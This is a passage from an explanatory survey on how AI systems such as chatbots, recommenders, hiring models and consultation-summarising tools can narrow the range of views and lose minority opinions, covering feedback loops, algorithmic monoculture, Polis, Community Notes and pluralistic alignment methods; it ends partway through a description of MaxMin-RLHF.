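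The results of political-leaning tests also depend on the task, so a chatbot can pass a test of even-handed argument and still give one-sided advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) first made six models choose a side on 220 contested questions. When asked to argue for either side, the models did so equally well and showed almost no trace of their own choice. When a user described a real decision and asked for advice, all six shifted towards their own position. On public policy, some went along with the user, some pressed their own view and some declined to take a side.

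Chatbots' answers also depend on what users reveal about themselves. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), which compared 31 models with German surveys on the environment, found that answers moved towards whatever ideology the user stated. A conservative and a liberal may therefore get different answers from the same chatbot, and both answers may differ from what most Germans or most Americans think. The parts of a system also do not all resemble the same people. The older reward models that Elle examined came closest to the views of less-educated Southerners, which is hard to reconcile with the liberal answers of finished chatbots.

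A model can disagree with the national majority and still offer a narrow range of views. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions*, compared six models with 978 survey respondents and found that the models' answers were less varied than Americans' opinions. Suppose 60% of a country opposes a policy and a chatbot recommends it in 92% of its answers. The chatbot departs from the majority's view but leaves little room for anyone who opposes the policy or would prefer a third option. A minority benefits from that departure only if it shares the chatbot's view.

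## How do these effects spread and build up over time?

When a chatbot gives a narrow range of answers, or a hiring model repeats a firm's old preferences, the effect can grow if later models are trained on data shaped by those outputs. Researchers call this a feedback loop. The effects can also spread across institutions when many employers or lenders use the same model, or different models that make similar mistakes.

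### Patrols that create their own records

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Their simplest case has one officer and two districts with equal crime. Each day the officer visits one district, with a probability equal to that district's share of the recorded crimes. Any crime the officer finds goes into the records. Nobody records crime in the other district that day, so the software gets no data on what it missed there, much as a firm never learns about the applicants it didn't interview. Mathematicians call this an urn model, because it works like drawing a coloured ball from an urn, then putting it back with another ball of the same colour.

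Suppose the records start with three crimes in A and two in B, and the officer finds one crime on every visit. The first few days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of a visit to A | District visited | Records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | A 4, B 2 |
| 2 | 67% | A | A 5, B 2 |
| 3 | 71% | B | A 5, B 3 |
| 4 | 63% | A | A 6, B 3 |

Different luck could have favoured B, but the split has no tendency to move towards the correct 50%. After the first day, A's expected share of the records is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, the same as before, and it doesn't change on any later day.

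Each run eventually settles on a fixed split, drawn at random from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting records. If A starts with three records and the other district with two, A ends up with more than 80% of patrols in 18% of runs and less than half in 31%. If they start with 300 and 200, A ends up with between 56% and 64% in about 95% of runs. A longer history therefore makes the original imbalance more likely to last, even though the districts have the same amount of crime.

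If crime rates differ at all, the loop eventually sends every patrol to one district. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, patrols have a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. B should get 52% of patrols in proportion to its crime, but its share approaches 100%. This would take extremely long with such a small difference. If both districts started with equal records, A's would have to grow roughly a thousandfold before B had twice as many. The shift is faster when the difference is larger. In a simulation based on estimated drug use in two Oakland districts, with 1% of old records expiring each day, nearly all patrols went to one district within 1,000 days, although its proportional share was only 56.7%.

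As a correction, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more of the records from districts that get more patrols. If 60% of patrols go to A, the police drop 60% of the crimes discovered in A and 40% of those discovered in B. A then gains 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 records a day and B gains 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so equal crime produces equal records and the split drifts towards 50%. A police force could do this without access to the program's code, because only the software's input changes. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program, the corrected predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the right ratio.

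Crimes that residents report do not depend on patrols, so including them weakens the loop but does not remove it. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is. If they record minor offences in A that they would overlook in B, equalising the number of visits will not remove that bias.

### Popular items become more popular

A recommender system chooses which films, songs or products a site shows each user. It shows popular items more often, so they gain more clicks, and the next version of the system learns from those clicks. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) lists the marginalising of minority expression among the resulting harms.

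People can produce a similar loop with very little help from software. *Good Question!* (2026) describes the Music Lab experiments of 2006, in which visible popularity turned small differences between songs into large gaps in downloads, and a 2013 experiment in which one upvote raised a post's final rating by 25%. In simulations from about 2018 to 2020 that added a recommender, small initial biases could grow into large imbalances. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that many simulations relied on explicit ratings and never retrained the recommender, unlike real platforms.

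Their own simulation started from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Over two simulated years, each person sometimes picked from 20 recommendations and sometimes chose independently, and the recommender retrained every month. The researchers varied the share of choices that came from recommendations from 0 to 100%. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all sales.

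On the Amazon data, heavier use of recommendations generally increased concentration. With the most extreme of eight algorithms, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody used recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Under that algorithm, raising the share of choices people took from recommendations from 20% to 80% increased coffee sales by 36% and reduced sales of electrical outlets by 86%. The effect was mild on Last.fm, where the top tracks gained plays mostly from people who already listened to them. In both cases concentration rose more and more slowly, which suggests it levels off before a few items take everything.

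Each person's choices also became less varied over time, even when nobody followed recommendations, so the recommender can't be the only cause. The simulated shoppers who chose independently drew 80% of their options from items that were already popular or that they had often bought before, which could narrow their choices without any algorithm.

Updates to a real platform's recommender can make consumption less concentrated. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept an older version of the recommender for 60 days while the other received every update. The updates moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles and towards moderately popular ones. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and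 1.2% for what people played. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, so the shift to less popular titles did not drive people away.

Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender recommends popular titles when it has too little data to tell who would like a less popular one. Better algorithms need less data, which weakens this feedback loop. But when the experiment compared newer algorithms with older ones, the least popular half of titles gained almost nothing, because even the newer algorithms had too little data about them. All the authors worked for Netflix. The experiment did not include viewing without recommendations, so it does not show whether recommendations concentrate viewing compared with having none.

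A different experiment shows a recommender learning from the effects of an intervention. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign to remind people to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. Luo explains that people's reactions to the promoted content revealed a demand the algorithm had not detected, and the algorithm then changed its recommendations to meet it. This suggests that even a short campaign can retrain a recommender in ways its designers did not intend, though the result isn't about popularity.

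### Do chatbots favour famous brands?

A chatbot that recommends products can favour famous brands because of its training text, even if it never learns from users' clicks. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity shopping questions for the Italian market and collected 19,200 answers. The chatbots mentioned and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Searching the web made almost no difference, as a brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it.

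Popular brands may have better products, so Monaco and colleagues also asked models to rank five product pages, changing only the names on one of them. That page's average rank fell from 3.21 under its real brand to 3.65 under an invented one. Among real brands, however, a more popular name gave no significant advantage. The disadvantage in this test came from being unfamiliar to the model, which hurts new companies but not necessarily small established ones. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) similarly found that models choosing between one real skincare brand and nine fictional ones with identical specifications picked the real one.

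*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026), by contrast, found "very limited evidence" of popularity bias. The six language models tested often left out large, established brands, and for cordless drills and hiking jackets they tended to favour premium brands over mass-market ones. The results may therefore depend heavily on the products and the questions. None of these studies followed brands over time, so they don't show a loop in which chatbots' recommendations make a brand more prominent in the text that later models learn from.

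### When a chatbot repeats its users' beliefs

A chatbot is shaped by people's opinions during training, it influences people through its answers, and the next chatbot learns from those people. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* whether this feedback loop could lead to lock-in, where one belief becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

Their mathematical model has N participants, one AI and N − 1 people, who all want to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each person takes a new, imprecise measurement. The AI combines the beliefs that people report to it and broadcasts the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. The model has two trust parameters:

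- λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's reported belief.
- λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's.

A weight of 1 means taking the other side's stated certainty at face value, while 0.1 means treating its belief as if it rested on a tenth of the evidence.

The trouble comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Maria has taken ten measurements and reports her belief to the AI. The AI's next estimate partly reflects those measurements, but Maria treats it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The AI then learns from her increased confidence.

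One unit of evidence from Maria counts as λ₁ units for the AI. When the AI broadcasts its estimate, each of the N − 1 people counts that evidence as λ₁λ₂ units, so the group now holds (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units in total, none of it new. Lock-in occurs if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, the repeated evidence grows with every round trip and overwhelms new measurements. People become certain of an answer that depends largely on random errors in the early measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that people's beliefs have zero probability of converging on the truth above the threshold, but converge on it with probability 1 at or below it.

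With N = 101 and both parameters at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is on the boundary. People still approach the truth, but with too much confidence. If both parameters rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21, and ten round trips multiply the old evidence by 6.7. At 0.09, the product is 0.81, and 12% of the old evidence remains after ten round trips.

Lock-in is not inevitable even with millions of users, because trust may change as a group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private discussion with five friends. If the AI simply averaged its users' beliefs, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

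### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues next used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person started with an opinion from the online forum r/ChangeMyView on one of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, an "authority" simulated by the same model read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. For example, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 on whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring.

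The researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and presented it as an expert. Because one language model played everyone, its leanings may also explain some of the convergence. The simulation shows that such a loop can eliminate disagreement, but it is weak evidence of how readily real people would give up their views.

For evidence from real people, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with older versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied these were, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The variety of these concepts fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers included every subject, variety fell in both groups.

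They also checked whether the trend changed abruptly when the site switched to a new version of a model, since most other influences change gradually. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study, but other measures gave less consistent results. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, and two of the results were statistically significant.

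These data cannot establish that a feedback loop caused the declines. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its newer human data, and people may use it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred. The measure also tracks which concepts people mention, not which side they take, so users could discuss fewer subjects but disagree about them just as much. A randomised experiment could help, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.

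Writing style provides some further evidence of convergence. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies that link language models to less varied writing on Reddit and in scientific papers. However, people can express opposing opinions in the same style.

### Rejected by every employer

If every employer screens applicants in its own way, an applicant misjudged by one firm has a fresh chance at the next. A shared model can remove that chance. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. The company built most of its models for particular jobs, but reused an applicant's game results for 330 days.

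The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If those rejections were independent, about 3% of people who made four applications would be rejected every time (0.418⁴), as would fewer than one in 5,000 of those who made ten. The actual rates were 10% and 4%. The expected rates are rough because rejection rates varied between jobs, but the researchers' more careful baseline was also lower than the actual rates. By contrast, assuming independence accurately predicted the results of an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies.

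When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. But people apply for a limited range of jobs. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that applicants would need to try 25 suitable jobs before their risk of failing every screen fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

Language models may create a similar problem even if employers choose different suppliers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. In a hiring simulation, 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About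 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent choices would have left out 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of this agreement is probably justified, since all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants were a poor match for it.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) investigates when in training such agreement arises. The researchers gave ten openly available models from different companies a job vacancy and two invented candidates. After training on next-word prediction alone, all ten models rejected the same 5.6% of candidates. After the later training, the figure was 17.3%, ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% across groups defined by race, gender and age. Age accounted for most of the inequality. The later training also made the models better at matching candidates' qualifications to jobs, so an employer testing a single model might see only an improvement.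 In the one model family that the researchers could follow stage by stage, the increase in age bias and the largest improvement in matching both came from training on example answers, which preceded preference training.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that if the number of jobs stays the same, a shared hiring model changes who misses out, but not how many people do. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If the firms rank the candidates identically, the first hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. If they rank the candidates differently, one candidate still ends up without a job.

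This is a good reply to the claim that shared models cause unemployment, but it doesn't help someone who keeps being rejected because of the same mistake. It also doesn't apply if every firm accepts anyone above a fixed score, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. Lending may be closer to that case, because a bank can approve more loans if more applicants qualify. If so, a shared credit model could increase the number of people every lender refuses, though there seems to be no lending dataset comparable to the one from pymetrics.

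Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously. A market with a single model loses the benefit of pooling judgements whose mistakes differ. It also extends the problem of selective labels from one firm to all firms, because none has a different model that might lead it to accept an unusual applicant. Firms could combine their models into one that keeps the advantages of variety, though it is unclear whether this would be practical. Discrimination may be easier to find and fix in a shared model, because auditors can trace outcomes to a single ranking.

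## Can AI summarise or mediate public opinion without losing dissent?

Chatbots and hiring models can favour common views as a side effect of how they are trained, but some systems are designed to combine opinions. Governments use them to sort replies to public consultations, and researchers have built them to help groups find common ground. These systems must leave some things out to produce a useful summary.

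### From thousands of comments to one summary

The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some receive more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult to help officials analyse them. The official record of its design, DSIT's *Consult* (2025), describes these steps:

1. A language model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
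2. It lists the common themes in each batch of responses, using the labels from step 1 to form the batches.
3. It merges similar themes from all the batches into a much shorter list.
4. It rewords the themes so that they take no side, such as "freedom of choice".
5. It goes through the responses again and assigns each one the themes that fit.

Officials can edit the themes, and they write the final report.

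A view held by only a few people can be lost at almost any step. Suppose 25 of 5,000 people point out that a new bus lane would block the entrance to a dialysis clinic, and the tool processes responses in batches of 100. Only four or five of the 50 batches are likely to contain the point more than once, so it rarely looks like a common theme. If the point does make it onto a list of themes, it may be merged with others under "access". The final count then shows how many people mentioned access, and an official who doesn't read the comments never learns about the clinic.

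Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that every summary of public comments determines what institutions learn, and that people should be able to trace a summary back to the original comments and contest how it represents them.

### Do AI summaries under-represent minority views?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing summaries of public opinion. It covers ten questions, such as whether the American government should provide basic health insurance and how to improve tipping. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and judged a summary, partly by how well it reflected their perspective.

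The researchers trained a small language model on these human judgements to predict, from a person's opinion and a summary, how that person would rate the summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 models. Average scores across four qualities, including neutrality and usefulness to policymakers, ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority opinion in two ways:

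- **Self-reported:** the writer answered "yes" when asked whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans.
- **Outlier:** a program converted each opinion into numbers that represent its meaning, then picked out the 10% that were least like their neighbours. It did this separately among people with the same stance on tariffs, and among people who wrote about similar topics on AI.

The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored for representation in the summaries.

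| Definition of a minority opinion | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Outlier | 0.03 | 0.04 |

One point on the five-point scale that people used equals 0.125 on the judge's 0-to-1 scale, so the largest gap is about two-thirds of a point and the others are between a sixth and a third. Randomly chosen groups of the same sizes showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the results. Choosing a different model would hardly help, because the gap for outliers across all ten questions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model.

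It is less clear that the summaries treated minority views unfairly. If a summary gives a view held by 10% of people a tenth of its space, those people will probably feel less well represented than the majority, even though the summary is proportionate. The instructions also asked the models only for "an overall summary" and did not mention minority views. Researchers could easily test whether asking for them explicitly helps.

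The two definitions also capture very different people, with fewer than 10% of those identified by either method identified by both. Neither definition is the same as holding a view that few others hold. One person who reported having a minority opinion said that more data was needed to judge the tariffs, but many others had said so too. One outlier used AI to help brew kombucha, which is unusual but isn't dissent. A more direct test would compare people on the less popular side of the tariff question with everyone else, but the researchers used people's stances only to sort them before looking for outliers.

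The judge model is another source of doubt. Its predictions of how well people felt represented correlated at 0.47 with their actual ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. That was better than the general-purpose language models the researchers tried, but the correlation fell to 0.20 on two new questions. The judge may also be worse at recognising unusual opinions in a summary, which would create a gap even if the summary covered them well. Having people with minority views rate the same summaries would settle whether this is happening.

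When the researchers gave two models 500 or 1,000 comments, the summaries did not consistently represent those near the beginning or end better, although the paper's introduction lists "order bias" among its findings. The number of comments mattered more. Average scores improved up to about 100 comments and then levelled off.

### Rare views in government consultations

Published evaluations of Consult mostly measure how well it handles common themes. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Officials checked the themes Consult assigned and left them unchanged for 60% of responses. Their corrections barely affected the ranking of themes by frequency, which the evaluation treats as the main influence on policy.

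A ranking of themes can stay the same even when an AI tool counts much less support for a rare view than people do. On one question, Consult assigned the rarest of ten themes to six responses, while the officials assigned it to ten. The theme ranked last in both counts.

The officials marked 793 responses (about 14%) as containing something outside the listed themes, whereas Consult marked 47. In about a third of the cases where officials added this label, they also removed Consult's label "no reason given", so in those cases Consult had recorded people who gave an unlisted reason as having given none.

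Some of the 793 labels were mistakes, and officials used others to mark negative responses that had no suitable theme. When they looked again, officials felt that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced before condensing it. Much of the loss therefore came from shortening and editing the list. Officials had helped to do this, and they wished they had changed the AI's themes less. Keeping more of the long list might preserve these views with little downside.

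The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covered a larger consultation, on reforms to health and disability benefits. Reviewers, who all started from Consult's themes, left them unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers who checked the same response agreed exactly 65% of the time. The evaluation concludes that Consult agreed with reviewers more than they agreed with each other. But two people who separately edit the same draft will often differ more from each other than from the draft, so this comparison makes Consult look better than it would in a test where people worked without it.

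This evaluation's ranking check excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, on the grounds that they would have less influence on the overall interpretation. Reviewers also found that 4.5% of responses made a substantive point that fitted none of the listed themes, a label Consult could not assign. The Incubator for AI reasonably took this as reassurance that no common theme was missing, but 4.5% of the 70,738 responses in this part of the test is about 3,200.

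The figure was almost identical for disabled people (4.41%) and people without a disability (4.39%). This is good evidence that the list of themes did not underrepresent disabled people as a group, but much weaker evidence about how well it covered minority opinions.

### Searching for rare points

In a public consultation, one person's point can matter more than a complaint that thousands share, because a consultation is not a vote. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) stresses that respondents choose whether to take part, and that a common theme does not necessarily deserve more influence on policy. The department's tool therefore looks for "golden insights", points that few people raise but that could be important for policy. It can also list supporters' and opponents' themes separately, so that the larger side does not crowd out the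 other.

In live use, the tool found 90% of the 749 rare themes on officials' final lists. But officials had made those lists by editing the tool's suggestions, so a rare view that both the tool and the officials missed would not count as an error. In blind tests, the tool found only 75% of the themes identified by people who analysed the responses without seeing its output. Those tests did not separate rare themes from common ones, so the number of rare views the tool misses is unknown.

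Officials also read a random sample of responses to check for missing themes. In the department's example, reading 120 of 5,000 responses gives about 95% confidence of seeing all 15 main themes, if each appears in at least 5% of responses. The 25 people who mentioned the dialysis clinic make up 0.5% of respondents, so a sample of 120 has about a 55% chance (0.995¹²⁰) of missing all of them.

Such gaps matter more if officials read fewer responses themselves. DSIT announced in *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response. Officials would still review the themes and how Consult sorted responses into them.

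Anyone who can submit many responses also gains influence when officials simply count them. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes a newspaper report on a University of Edinburgh study of a 2023 British consultation on vaping. The health department identified 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans. If officials had counted every response and all the fraudulent ones had opposed the plans, support would have appeared to be 19%. Officials therefore need to filter out bots, but a careless filter could also remove real opponents who make the same arguments as the bots.

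### Revising a statement after criticism

People can protect their views if they can correct the AI's account of them. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a product that transcribes small-group conversations and analyses them while the participants are still in the room, so they can challenge its conclusions.

The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024, uses criticism from a group's members to revise a statement written for the whole group. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who studied the conditions for fair discussion. Each member first writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses those predicted rankings to pick a winner. Members then criticise the winning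 statement, and the language model writes new drafts based on their criticisms.

Suppose five people discuss free childcare. Four want it, but Elena objects that parents who look after their children at home would get nothing. The AI's first statement might support free childcare. After Elena criticises it, a revised statement might also call for similar help for parents at home.

The voting rule alone would not protect Elena. A draft wins if it beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote, so four people who agree can always outvote her. Her objection will be in the winning draft only if the language model includes it in one that the others also accept.

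Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, reviews the tests, which involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in 2023. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. The revised statements included criticisms from the minority, but support grew more for majority positions than for minority ones, and opinions tended to move towards the majority.

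The procedure can thus keep a minority's argument in the text while reducing the number of people who hold the minority view. This may be good if dissenters changed their minds because they heard better reasons, but bad if they gave in because a polished statement made agreement seem inevitable. We can't tell which happened just from the direction in which opinions moved.

People who distrust AI may also stay out of discussions that it mediates, leaving their views unrepresented. Sharoff cites a study of 1,850 Germans which found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. The participants had not seen the results of such a discussion, so some might change their minds after trying one.

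### Mapping camps instead of merging them

Polis, an online platform that Taiwan used in 2015 to debate rules for Uber, can represent public opinion without producing a single statement. Participants write short comments and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, but cannot reply to each other. The software groups people who vote alike, then shows a map of the groups and the comments that best distinguish each one.

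Polis also looks for comments that every group supports. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a comment as

(number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The added 1 and 2 stop a few votes from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%. In this invented debate about a city centre, camp A has 80 people and camp B has 20, and everybody votes on every comment.

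| Comment | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban private cars | 75 | 4 | 79% | 0.21 |
| Run buses later at night | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 |
| The plan blocks an ambulance route | 8 | 18 | 26% | 0.09 |

A simple count would rank the car ban first, but Polis ranks the late buses first because both camps like them. Camp A therefore cannot win just by being four times as large. However, Polis also ranks the warning about ambulances last, and would do so even if the warning were true.

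The map partly makes up for this. It would show the warning as typical of camp B, so an official could read it and check the route. But if those 26 people were spread evenly across the two camps, the warning would no longer distinguish either camp. Polis is therefore better at protecting a minority whose members vote alike on many subjects than at protecting people who share one unpopular opinion.

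Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, favour such platforms but acknowledge that condensing thousands of opinions without losing minority perspectives is difficult. They are also wary of using language models for this, because minority views are often scarce in both the models' training data and their summaries.

### Requiring agreement across camps

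Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, applies a stricter rule. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. The core of its published method predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the average of all ratings and i_u is how generous the rater is. The algorithm calculates the rater's viewpoint, f_u, from how people have rated other notes, while f_n measures how strongly the note appeals to one side. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and X has used a threshold of 0.40 for it.

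In a simplified example, two camps have viewpoints of +1 and −1, raters are equally generous, and the average rating is 0.5, where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". The formula then makes i_n the midpoint between the two camps' ratings, minus 0.5.

| Note | Helpful to larger camp | Helpful to smaller camp | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan attack | 90% | 10% | 0 | No |
| Correction both camps accept | 95% | 90% | 0.425 | Yes |
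| Correct but unwelcome to the larger camp | 30% | 95% | 0.125 | No |

If the larger camp supplied 80% of the raters, 74% of all raters would call the partisan attack helpful, but X still would not show it. Recruiting more raters from the same camp would not change that, because the formula would attribute their support to their viewpoint.

The same rule hides the correct note. Its supporters can't get it published by finding more people who agree with them, and better evidence helps only if it persuades the other camp. The larger camp faces the same obstacle when it is right and the smaller one rejects the facts. Each camp in effect has a veto, so a minority can block the majority's notes but can't force publication of its own.

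Letting either camp veto a note makes sense when a wrong note would do more harm than a missing one. A veto suits public consultations poorly, because officials can check a rare warning before acting on it. A Polis-style map would at least show them that a separate camp had raised the problem with the ambulance route, whereas a Community Notes-style rule would hide the warning until the other camp accepted it.

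## Which changes to training and output protect minority views, and at what cost?

Polis and Community Notes sort opinions that people have already expressed. Developers can also change how a model learns from people who disagree, or how it presents their disagreement to users. Researchers call this pluralistic alignment. The methods they have tested so far usually lower answer quality, require extra data or reduce users' privacy.

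### Three aims for one question

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" In their hypothetical example, 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to do so with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

- A model can cover the range of defensible views by setting out all three positions in one answer. The technical name is Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a society treats as open to debate.
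- It can follow a stated perspective (steerable pluralism). If a user asks it to put access for people with limited mobility first, it argues consistently from that priority. Jury learning does something similar for content filters, because the user chooses whose judgements count.
- It can match a population's shares (distributional pluralism). Over many replies, it favours the three positions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

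A model can achieve one of these aims and fail at the others. If its replies match the shares overall but each gives only one position, four in five people who ask once won't see the case for keeping current access. If it covers all three positions without saying how common each one is, users may think the positions have equal support.

A model that matches the shares of a whole population can also make large errors about the groups within it, as in the earlier case where the model swaps the figures of two equal-sized groups, 80% and 20%. Total variation distance, a common measure of error, is half the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares, and it ranges from 0 to 1. In this case it is 0 for the whole population but (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6 within each group.

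Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by their aim and by whose opinions they used as the standard. Only four aimed to cover the range of views, and none of those compared countries or demographic groups. Yet this is the aim that matters most to someone who reads only one chatbot answer to a disputed question.

### Less sharpening

Ordinary preference training turns an 80/20 split among raters into an almost certain win for the majority's answer. Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues designed to reduce this effect, splits the penalty for drifting from the reference model into two parts:

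β × divergence = β × H(π, π_ref) − β × H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model's answers, which is larger when the model spreads its probability over more of them. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is larger when the trained model often gives answers that were improbable under the reference model. Ordinary training gives both parts the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy its own weight, α, so the developer maximises

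average score + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

If a share p of raters prefers x to y, the best model gives x a probability proportional to

π_ref(x)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

and y a probability proportional to the same expression with 1 − p in place of p. The table shows what happens to a view that 20% of raters prefer, if β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers equally often.

| α | Replies with the minority's answer |
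|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 20% |

A developer could also get 20% by raising β to 1 in ordinary training, but the reference model would then have much more influence on the output. Suppose 80% of raters prefer x, but the reference model gives y in 90% of replies. The trained model gives x in 76% of replies when α = 1 and β = 0.1, but in only 31% when both are 1.

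Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. They compared it with the usual way of getting more varied text, which is to raise the "temperature", a setting that controls how random each word choice is. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off between variety and quality on all nine combinations of measures. Quality still fell when they pushed variety far enough, but the text never became mostly nonsense, unlike text generated at high temperatures.

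In maths, ordinary training did best on easy and medium problems. Soft Preference Learning did better only on hard problems where the model had many attempts, because a more varied model eventually tries an approach that the ordinary one repeatedly misses. Slocum and colleagues got the best overall results with α between β and 1. Doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the frequency of the minority's answer from about one reply in a million to one in a thousand. A developer who chooses the α that gives the best quality may therefore still be far from proportional representation.

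Varied output is also not necessarily representative. When asked for stories about a doctor, the ordinary model repeatedly named her Amelia, while a model trained with Soft Preference Learning used more names. That variety is useful in fiction, but it is little evidence that an unpopular opinion on immigration would appear in proportion to the share of people who hold it.

### Helping the worst-off group

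MaxMin-RLHF changes whom the model tries to please. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed these steps:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group the developer expects to find.
2. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's comparisons, then refit each model to its own raters. Repeat until the groups stop changing.
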